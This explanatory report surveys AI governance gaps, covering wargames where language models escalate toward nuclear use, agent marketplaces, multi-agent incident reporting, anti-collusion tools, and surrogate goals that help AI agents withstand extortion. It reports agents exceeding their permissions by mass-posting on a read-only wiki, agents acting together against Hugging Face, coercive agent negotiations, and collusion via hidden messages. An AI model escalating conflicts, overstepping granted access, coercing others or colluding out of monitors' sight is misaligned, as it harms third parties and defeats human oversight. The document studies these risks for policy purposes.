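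Researchers have tested the risk from AI advice by putting language models in charge of simulated countries. The 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, described earlier, helped start this work. Besides the general tendency to escalate, it found arms races between the countries and, in rare cases, the use of nuclear weapons. The models often escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict. All five models are now several generations old, so the study is best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

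It also had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people by giving both the models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

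In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

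No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The conflict sped up when each side believed the other would do what it said, although theories of deterrence usually treat credibility as stabilising. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Payne's game also included accidents that an opponent could mistake for deliberate escalation. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. Only that leader knew about the change. The opponent saw the attack and had to decide whether to believe any explanation that followed.

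Deadlines changed the results sharply. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a time limit but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six without a time limit but only two of six with one. There were few games, and the scenarios differed in other ways too. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it passive, whereas Payne found that it could turn to strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

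Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to that country's survival. They put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

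In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models.

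### How much the simulations prove

A sceptic can object that these findings are weak evidence about the systems armed forces actually use. No government is known to have put a chatbot in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Payne's games all ended with a winner, most of them by knockout, which may have made compromise look like defeat. Real leaders can settle, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. The models' answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues got the same choice in all five runs for only 43% of their escalation questions, and they accept that a pattern counts as a model's tendency only if it survives repetition and rewording. Earlier work they cite found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

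The usual reply is that a model can do harm without launch authority. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even when the people in charge keep every promise about human control. The instability of the models' answers does little to reduce this risk, because a staff officer in a crisis may ask once and pass on the answer without knowing that another try would have produced a different one.

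The objection is right that a rate of 23% in a multiple-choice test does not estimate how often a deployed adviser would recommend a nuclear threat, and nobody should use it to calculate the odds of war. Military systems may also have different training, instructions and data. But the simulations are evidence against approving such a system just because it behaves sensibly in a few test scenarios. Time limits, wording and the country it advises can all change the result, and a real crisis would change several of these at once.

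### How much of the problem arms control covers

Arms-control bodies work on military AI, but they cover escalation between military AI systems much less thoroughly than competition law covers pricing or financial regulation covers market crashes.

Authority over military AI systems is divided between the parties to a possible conflict. Some defence ministries set rules for their own systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use, and requires designs that reduce unintended engagements. But a ministry can't set rules for the other side's systems. The UN Security Council could in theory act on both sides, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

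Detection is weak for similar reasons. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how much of a decision an officer has handed to software, and an update could change that overnight. Verifying promises about such delegation raises further technical problems. States also have little duty to tell each other about failures. The December 2025 draft asked them to investigate incidents that might involve breaches of humanitarian law, so it would not cover a near miss between two unmanned ships that harmed nobody.

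The remedies depend on people having time to use them. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause worked because all the traders went through one exchange, which could stop them together. Two navies have no such intermediary. Either can switch off its own system, but a commander who does so during an exchange of fire may leave the fleet undefended against an opponent whose system is still running. Hotlines help when a crisis unfolds over hours and the other side answers.

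Design know-how is harder to judge because armed forces keep much of theirs secret. Secret knowledge has limited value here anyway, since both sides in a crisis need safe systems and neither will learn from the other's classified tests. The public simulations measure how models behave and how easily their behaviour changes. None of the four tested whether a model trained to give less escalatory advice still gave good advice.

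A useful military AI adviser would have to avoid starting an escalation spiral without giving the other side a reason to apply more pressure. This is harder than training a model to be peaceful. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from its restraint in the open-ended games, and a government whose adviser always recommended backing down would soon ignore it or find that its rivals had learned to apply more pressure. The experts who meet in Geneva in 2027 have no mandate to work out how to build a better adviser. Alignment researchers could work on this without waiting for a treaty, though they could not make any army adopt the result.

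## Who oversees interactions between AI agents outside these three fields?

Many AI agents deal with each other in ways that don't involve rivals' prices, securities or weapons. A traveller's agent may book a room from a hotel's agent, or a dozen coding agents may work on the same software at once. No single authority is responsible for such dealings. Any legal coverage would have to come from contract, tort and consumer law, and from the newer laws about AI itself.

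### Agents that shop and pay

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a cheap hotel in Lyon. The hotel's agent offers a non-refundable room with a spa package, and the traveller's agent accepts and pays. The traveller never saw the terms and doesn't want the spa. Did he agree to the purchase? Can he get his money back from his bank? Who is liable if the hotel's agent misled the traveller's agent?

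Contract law mostly settles whether a deal between programs is valid when no person consented to its specific terms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal similarly upheld trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test would be harder to apply to a language model, whose owner may have typed a single request and written no bargaining rules.

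The rules for payment disputes are less settled. American banks must refund most unauthorised electronic payments, but generally not those made by someone the customer gave the card to. That exception makes sense for a card lent to a relative, but it is unclear how it applies to software. Payment companies are working on better proof of consent. Google's protocol for agent payments, which Mastercard, PayPal and dozens of other organisations helped develop, relies on digitally signed "mandates", according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). A mandate could prove that the traveller allowed his agent to spend €150 a night, but not that he would have chosen this room.

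In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. EU consumer law also lets shoppers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, although not hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

General law already covers most individual purchases that go wrong. Courts can fill the remaining gaps as cases arise, though few people will sue over an unwanted €40 spa package. General law helps much less when a whole market works badly but nobody in it has wronged anyone.

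### A simulated marketplace

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase by

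customer's gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants dishes that cost $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the customer also needs parking and the restaurant has none, the same purchase leaves the customer $18 worse off.

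GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the system gave them the three best matches. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but in their mildest case the advantage was 4.5-fold, with agents choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

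A business that sells to such agents gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food. If all businesses respond to this incentive, they may race to answer fastest and leave customers worse off. The experiment did not show such a race, because its agents could not learn from one sale to the next. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier. Only the race would be an interaction harm, since the bias itself is a flaw in a single agent that its developer could find by testing it alone.

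No business in such a race would be breaking consumer law. The law already bans other tactics used in the experiment, such as inventing awards and customer reviews, which fooled some of the weaker models. A marketplace operator could prevent the race by holding all offers until a deadline and releasing them together, if it had a reason to. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, might be able to require this after a market investigation, but few other authorities have that power.

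### Groups of general-purpose agents

In July 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents acted together in harmful ways against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several authorities could claim a mandate over OpenAI's conduct, but none had a specific mandate over how AI agents act together.

The difference may not matter much in this case, because all the agents belonged to one developer. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, without needing to work out which agent did what.

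The case would be harder if the agents came from three different companies. Under tort law, several careless firms can be liable for the same loss, but the victim has to show that they were careless, and each company may have tested its own agent properly. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, make claims somewhat easier. They cover software, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. But only individuals can claim under these rules, and not for purely financial losses, so the rules would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

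American laws written for AI leave gaps as well. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July incident may not have qualified. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to help with that investigation.

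The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the incident. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the AI Act does not apply while a model is being tested, but does once the model gets out and affects the EU market. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

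Even a broad reading would split supervision of some interactions. The AI Office oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most others. If OpenAI's own agent and a start-up's agent together caused trouble on a shared network, they could have different supervisors.

### Can an incident report cover several AI systems?

Two reporting duties in the AI Act could reveal such cases. Article 55 makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 makes providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or hiring, report serious incidents to national authorities, which must then notify the Commission. A serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental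 rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is caused by one system and one event. Two of its three authors work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on these risks.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), set a more flexible test of causation than this suggests. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, and indirect causes count too. The test does not limit a harm to one cause, and a footnote quotes an OECD definition that refers to "one or more AI systems".

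The test is hard to apply when more systems contribute to a harm than were needed to cause it. Suppose that AI systems helping to run a power grid each move 10 megawatts of demand to the same hour, and that the grid fails if the extra demand reaches 100 megawatts. With ten systems, removing any one would have prevented the failure, so all ten are causes. With twelve, removing one still leaves 110 megawatts, so every provider could argue that its system made no difference. The words "in its concrete form" may resolve this, because with one system fewer the overload would have been smaller or come later. The Commission could remove the doubt with one worked example.

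The draft also requires an incident or malfunction, and its examples include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". If all twelve systems did what their makers intended, only the last example could apply. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that interaction with other AI systems can cause unexpected behaviour. This is their best proposal because it would remove a provider's easiest excuse for not reporting.

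The two best-known examples of harm from interacting systems, German petrol prices and the 2010 flash crash, would be hard to report even if the Act had better wording on joint causes. Higher prices and trading losses are not among the listed harms, and the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out petrol pricing and share trading.

Some other parts of the EU's rules take interaction into account. Under the AI Act's recitals, providers that monitor high-risk systems after release should, where relevant, analyse how these interact with other AI systems (European Union, 2024). Draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as a single system when deciding whether the high-risk rules apply, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This stops a firm from avoiding the rules by splitting a task among several agents. This approach probably would not cover independent firms' agents that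 happen to interact, because nobody intended them to serve a common purpose. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so reports under Article 73 may be rare before then.

For general-purpose models, the practical problem so far has been deciding which incidents are serious enough to report. The threshold is vague, so much depends on what a company chooses to disclose. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German developers' wiki that they had permission only to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. OpenAI filed an incident report, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found the event hard to fit into the legal definition of a serious incident. The company filed no formal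 report about another recent security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers slightly more. Hennis points out that under the code, companies are also supposed to consider "near misses" when they review their safety measures. An unplanned gathering of agents that harmed nobody could count as a near miss, but companies mostly use this information themselves.

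### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Some researchers hope to fill these gaps with methods that already work on people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the tools used against human collusion into five groups and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents.

| Tool against human collusion | Equivalent for AI agents | Main difficulty |
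|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, remove tools or exclude the agent | Finding which agent is responsible, and recognising it after an update |
| Leniency for those who confess | Spare the first agent that reports the others | False reports, and agents unaware that they are colluding |
| Monitoring and audits | Record messages, actions and shared memory | Telling coordination from similar training, and finding hidden messages |
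| Market design | Hide bids, delay information or mix different models | Blocking useful cooperation as well |
| Governance | Test in stages and let people shut the system down | Millions of interactions for a few people to review |

Idowu and colleagues treat attribution as the main obstacle to sanctions, because nobody can trace a collusive outcome to particular parts of a neural network. They also worry that a developer could change 1% of a banned model and release it under a new name. Both problems are smaller if the penalty falls on the company that runs the agent. Courts fine firms for cartels without having to explain how employees' brains produced the decision to collude, and a company remains liable after it updates its software. This only works if someone can identify who runs an agent, which is harder on an open network than in a marketplace where every agent must register.

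Leniency transfers less well. It works on human cartels because their members know what they have done and fear that another member will confess first. A pricing program that has merely learned to keep prices high has nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal that rewards behaviour instead of confession. The first program to cut its price would receive a guaranteed income if the others punished it with cuts of their own. In theory, this gives every program an incentive to cut first, so nobody has to pay the guarantee. But the scheme depends on price cuts, and groups of coding agents have no obvious equivalent.

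Monitoring could work better on AI agents than on people, since software can record every message and action. Within one company, the main obstacle is cost. When agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only its own agent's side of the conversation and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The case studies in the paper mostly concern pricing, where competition law is already strongest. Outside pricing, it is often unclear which cooperation to discourage. Competition law can start from the assumption that rival sellers should decide independently, but coding agents on a shared project are supposed to exchange information and divide up the work. Preventing them from communicating would make collusion harder, but it would also make the project nearly impossible.

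Staged testing and human-controlled shutdowns are easier to apply in other fields, because neither requires proof of collusion. A developer can run a large group of agents in a closed simulation before giving it access to real systems, and can stop the whole group if something goes wrong. If the agents belong to several companies, however, someone needs the authority to decide which joint actions justify a shutdown and to order one. Outside finance, no regulator clearly has that job.

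## What is still missing on making AI systems resistant to threats?

An AI agent that can spend its owner's money could be a target for extortion. Suppose another agent writes to a restaurant's agent and demands $4,000. If the restaurant doesn't pay, the sender will spend $1,000 on fake reviews that would cost the restaurant $10,000 in lost business. The developer of the restaurant's agent has to decide in advance how it should respond.

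### Threats, warnings and hard bargains

This message is a threat because the sender has no use for the fake reviews except as a way to get paid. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless the restaurant pays an overdue bill is giving a fair warning, since it would stop anyway to protect itself. A booking site that fines the restaurant for a false listing is punishing it for something it has already done. A wine merchant who won't sell a case for less than $4,000 is driving a hard bargain, but the restaurant is no worse off than if the two had never met.

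People dispute these labels because they disagree about what to compare the outcome with. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in a 1969 essay on coercion that a proposal is a threat if it makes someone worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. But what people normally expect can differ from what they are entitled to. If the merchant has charged $3,000 for ten years and suddenly demands $4,000, the demand looks like a threat compared with last month's price, but like a hard bargain compared with the two parties never having met.

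The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2021. Pakistan International Airlines had threatened to stop supplying tickets to Times Travel, a small agency that depended on selling them, unless the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The court held that this was not duress, because the airline was entitled to end the contract and genuinely believed it owed nothing.

An agent that refuses every conditional demand would ignore a supplier's fair warning and lose its deliveries. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggested that teaching machines to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem, partly because threats are hard to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade.

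### When a threat pays

Let p be the chance that the restaurant's agent yields, and suppose the threatener always carries out the threat if it refuses. In thousands of dollars,

threatener's expected gain = 4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1,

target's expected loss = 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p.

The threatener therefore gains on average only if the agent yields more than 20% of the time. At a yield rate of 80%, the threatener expects to gain 3.0 and the restaurant to lose 5.2. The restaurant loses more than the threatener gains because the agent refuses one time in five, and the threatener then spends 1 to destroy 10.

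Once the message has arrived, the agent loses 4 if it pays and risks losing 10 if it refuses. An agent that only minimises its expected loss should pay if it thinks the threatener is more than 40% likely to follow through. Daniel Ellsberg analysed blackmail in much this way in lectures in 1959. A threatener who knows the agent reasons like this will try to look determined, even though following through with the fake reviews after a refusal would waste money.

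### Refusal policies

The obvious defence is to build an agent that never pays. If threateners believe it won't pay, they expect to lose 1 on every threat, so they stop making threats and the restaurant loses nothing.

But a slightly tougher agent can be worse than a soft one. If the agent yields to 25% of threats instead of 80%, the threatener still expects to gain 0.25 and keeps threatening, while the restaurant's expected loss rises from 5.2 to 8.5. The restaurant benefits only if the agent yields to fewer than 20% of threats and the threatener knows this.

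Even if the restaurant refuses every threat, it still loses when some threateners don't believe it will refuse, don't check, or want to make an example of it. It loses 10 for each threat they carry out, so if more than 52% of the original threats still arrive and the threateners follow through, it loses more than the 5.2 it lost before.

Current language models already refuse some threats, even though no one designed a policy for this. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to pressure another and gave it tools that could do real harm within the simulation. When the target was reviewing the first agent's work, coercion had less effect than persuasion or deception. Targets that rejected the work after a threat usually said the threat had not affected their decision.

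In the same study, two personal assistants negotiated when to hold a meeting. An agent told to coerce the other got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting, often because the target offered a compromise and the coercing agent held out for more. That figure may be too high, because the researchers stopped these negotiations after eight turns instead of twelve. Threats helped some agents in this setting, and targets that resisted could still end up without a meeting.

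### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are a different defence, which reduces the damage from threats without trying to stop them. The owner gives the agent an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, and the agent treats threats against that goal exactly as it would treat threats against the owner. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name a year later.

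The restaurant's agent could, for example, care as much about the threatener burning $1,000 of its own money as about $1,000 of fake reviews. The threatener can then say "pay $4,000 or I burn $1,000". It pays the same price for carrying out either threat, and the agent yields to either 80% of the time. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| What happens | Threatener | Restaurant, fake-review threat | Restaurant, money-burning threat |
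|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener follows through | −1 | −10 | 0 |

The threatener's expected payoff is still 3.0. The restaurant's expected loss falls from 5.2 to 3.2, because it now loses only the ransoms. Surrogate goals don't reduce the ransoms, so a developer would still want other defences.

Baumann's example of a surrogate goal was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He chose something that almost never occurs so that an agent that cared about it would behave normally the rest of the time. A surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the owner's real goals, or one act could harm both. And it should leave threats about as profitable as before, since more profitable threats would invite more extortion, and less profitable ones would give threateners a reason to punish agents that adopt the goal.

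### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play a game that leaves no party worse off, whatever outcome they would otherwise have reached. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in a 2022 paper on people who delegate decisions to agents. In the table above, the threatener's payoffs don't change and the restaurant's either stay the same or improve, so we can tell that neither is worse off without predicting whether the agent will pay.

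Such predictions often make agreement difficult. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between having Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them a sure $5. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and even they may disagree about that.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how two players in a game of Chicken could do better even if they won't toss a coin to decide who dares and who swerves. Neither wants the coin toss if each expects to dare while the other swerves, because each then expects a payoff of 5, and the toss is worth only 3 on average.

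The players instead sign a contract, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The contract converts each pair of answers into real actions and payments. The second player can also "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without the contract, the second player would never concede, because swerving always gives that player more. But 8 is the largest total available, and the contract lets the players share it.

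| Choices | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays back 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve. Every payoff under the contract is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. If they also make the same choices, neither can lose by signing.

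The argument assumes that players never choose an option if a different one would be better for them whatever their opponent does, and that they treat two games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally. That assumption is reasonable for ideal players, but language models often behave differently when the wording changes, so a developer could not take it for granted.

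*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) uses a construction called renegotiation. Each player submits a program, and the programs first compute what their default versions would do. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs support renegotiation, they replace it with one that is at least as good for each player. A developer has to choose the replacement carefully. For example, if refusing a threat always led to a painless settlement, the target would have a reason to refuse more often, which would change the default outcome.

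Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players pay each other, destroy some of their own payoff, or sell an outsider a security whose value depends on the answers. With outside buyers, improvements exist in almost every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, improvements were substantially more common with these additions than with earlier methods. Most of these options require both sides to sign a binding contract first, which rival companies might do but an anonymous extortionist won't. A surrogate goal is more practical against an extortionist because only the target has to adopt it.

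### Giving language models a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

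The model should yield to the surrogate threat as often as it originally yielded to the ordinary one, and should never yield to the pointless one. At first, some models refused every threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the basic prompt before the main experiment.

They then compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
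- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary version, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model with extra training for the rewriting step.
- Fine-tuning trained a model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might refuse it more often. A threatener who noticed this would go back to fake reviews.

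Fine-tuning matched the model's original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt changed them by more than 10% when the models answered without reasoning first. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

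These results are encouraging but narrow. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers got usable answers from GPT-3.5 for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because it often refused to rewrite threats. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only yield or refuse. A real restaurant could also call the police or respond to fake reviews with advertising, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money is.

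### Will threateners accept the substitute?

In the basic version of surrogate goals, the threatener gains nothing by targeting the surrogate goal instead, and may have private reasons not to. Baumann treats such private information as one of two main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and models it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

Suppose the threatener has a friend who will write the fake reviews for free. An ordinary threat is now worth 3.2, because the threatener loses nothing if the agent refuses, while a surrogate threat is still worth 3.0. The developer could make the agent yield to surrogate threats 85% of the time, which would raise their value to 3.25. The threatener would then switch to surrogate threats, and the restaurant's expected loss would rise only from 3.2 to 3.4. But if the threatener were bluffing about the friend's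 help, the restaurant would pay more ransoms than necessary.

Alternatively, the agent could yield to ordinary threats slightly less often, say 75% of the time instead of 80%. This would reduce the value of an ordinary threat at the usual cost to 2.75, so the surrogate would be more attractive. But if the threatener hadn't heard of the surrogate goal, the restaurant's expected loss would rise from 5.2 to 5.5. Both adjustments cost little in this example, but a developer would need some idea of the threatener's costs to make them.

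A threatener might also threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that can be harmed to any degree, such as preventing large platinum spheres, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to create a bigger sphere. This helps against someone who only wants money, but not against a rival who would enjoy ruining the restaurant.

### Can the agent keep the added goal?

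The restaurant has a reason to cheat, because it would like threateners to believe that its agent cares about money being burned, but would also like the agent to refuse to give in whenever somebody threatens to burn some. The agent may have similar incentives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently came up with a related idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal might protect that goal with another surrogate, or drop it to avoid being threatened. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, but admits that it isn't clear how to build this in.

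Outsiders usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. If the agent never acts on the surrogate goal except when threatened, they have little evidence that the goal is real. If it acts on the goal at other times, it wastes its owner's resources. Software agents may avoid this problem if the threatener can inspect or simulate them, but this requires a credible way for an AI system to bind itself. If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, the restaurant's expected loss is 5.2, the same as without the goal, as long as the agent still responds to ordinary threats as before.

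### Does refusal provoke harsher threats?

A threatener with many potential victims may punish one refusal to influence the others. The threatener loses 1 by following through against the restaurant, but gains 0.05 for each percentage point by which another victim becomes more likely to pay. It therefore breaks even if ten other restaurants each become two points more likely to pay. Threateners could also use larger threats to discourage developers from adopting refusal policies, and those threats would target something the owner really values.

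Supporters of refusal can answer that a larger threat is no more profitable if the agent will never give in. That is true once every agent refuses and everyone believes it, but during the transition some victims would still give in and some threateners would still test the others. Baumann therefore suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that retaliation hits the surrogate rather than its original goals. This order makes sense if surrogate goals work, but nobody has yet shown that they do against a real threatener.

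### What extortion law and security policy already provide

The sceptic can point to extortion law, which long predates AI research and clearly gives authorities power to act in the example. In the United States, the Hobbs Act punishes extortion that affects interstate commerce with up to 20 years in prison. In England, blackmail means making an unwarranted demand with menaces and carries up to 14 years. The English offence depends on what the person making the demand believed, so it would be awkward to apply if an AI agent told only to "collect more money" had invented the threat itself.

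Extortion law restricts what a developer's agent may do to others, but it doesn't cover how an agent should respond to threats. It can even weaken the case for a surrogate goal. Suppose the risk of prosecution lowers the threatener's expected payoff by 3.5 for each threat of fake reviews. The threat is then worth 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 to the threatener, so nobody makes it and the restaurant loses nothing. But a court might not consider it a crime to demand money while threatening to burn one's own. If so, adopting the surrogate goal would make extortion profitable again, and the restaurant would lose 3.2. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful where the law is weak, for instance against foreign gangs, hostile states or agents that nobody can trace.

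Limits on ransomware payments come closer to a design rule. The US Treasury has warned that paying a gang under sanctions can be illegal even if the victim didn't know who the gang was. North Carolina bans its public bodies from paying, and in July 2025 the British government said it would do the same for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A developer can follow such a ban by blocking the payment. The ban also makes refusal more credible, since the victim cannot legally change its mind. But a partial ban could leave victims worse off. In the example, if the yield rate fell from 80% to 30%, threats would still be profitable and the average loss would rise from 5.2 to 8.2.

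Ordinary security advice works better here. If a company can restore its files from backups for less than the ransom, refusing is cheaper than paying, and the company doesn't need to commit to refusing in advance. Good backups also make the owner's AI agent more resistant to threats without any change to the agent. Backups don't help against threats to publish stolen data, or against fake reviews.

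Hostage policy provides the best evidence on the harm that refusing to give in to threats can do. The United States government has long said that it makes no concessions to hostage-takers. New America, a think tank, found in 2017 that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their European hostages but only 25% of their American ones, and found no clear evidence that the policy protected Americans from kidnapping. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler concluded in 2016 that concessions encourage further kidnappings. Both findings could be right if kidnappers often seize whichever Westerner they can reach and learn the nationality later. In that case refusal slightly protects every potential victim but greatly harms the actual hostage. Italy made ransoms harder to pay in 1991 by freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families. AI developers can learn from these policies that refusal deters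 threats only if the people making them can tell beforehand who will refuse, but the policies don't show how to make a model refuse consistently.

The research closest to this work is deterrence theory. Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s why a threat needs both the power to hurt and a way to spare those who comply, and why giving up the freedom to back down can be an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues cite both Schelling and Ellsberg. But deterrence theory is mostly about governments that want their own threats to work. It does not explain how to train an agent to tell a threat from a warning or to treat two different threats alike.

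The sceptic is right about authority, at least in countries with working courts, and partly right about remedies. Design know-how comes mainly from a small group of researchers who often write papers together. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for one researcher's work on the language-model experiment and for most of the computing that AI companies' free access didn't cover, so alignment funding isn't duplicating a regulator's spending here.

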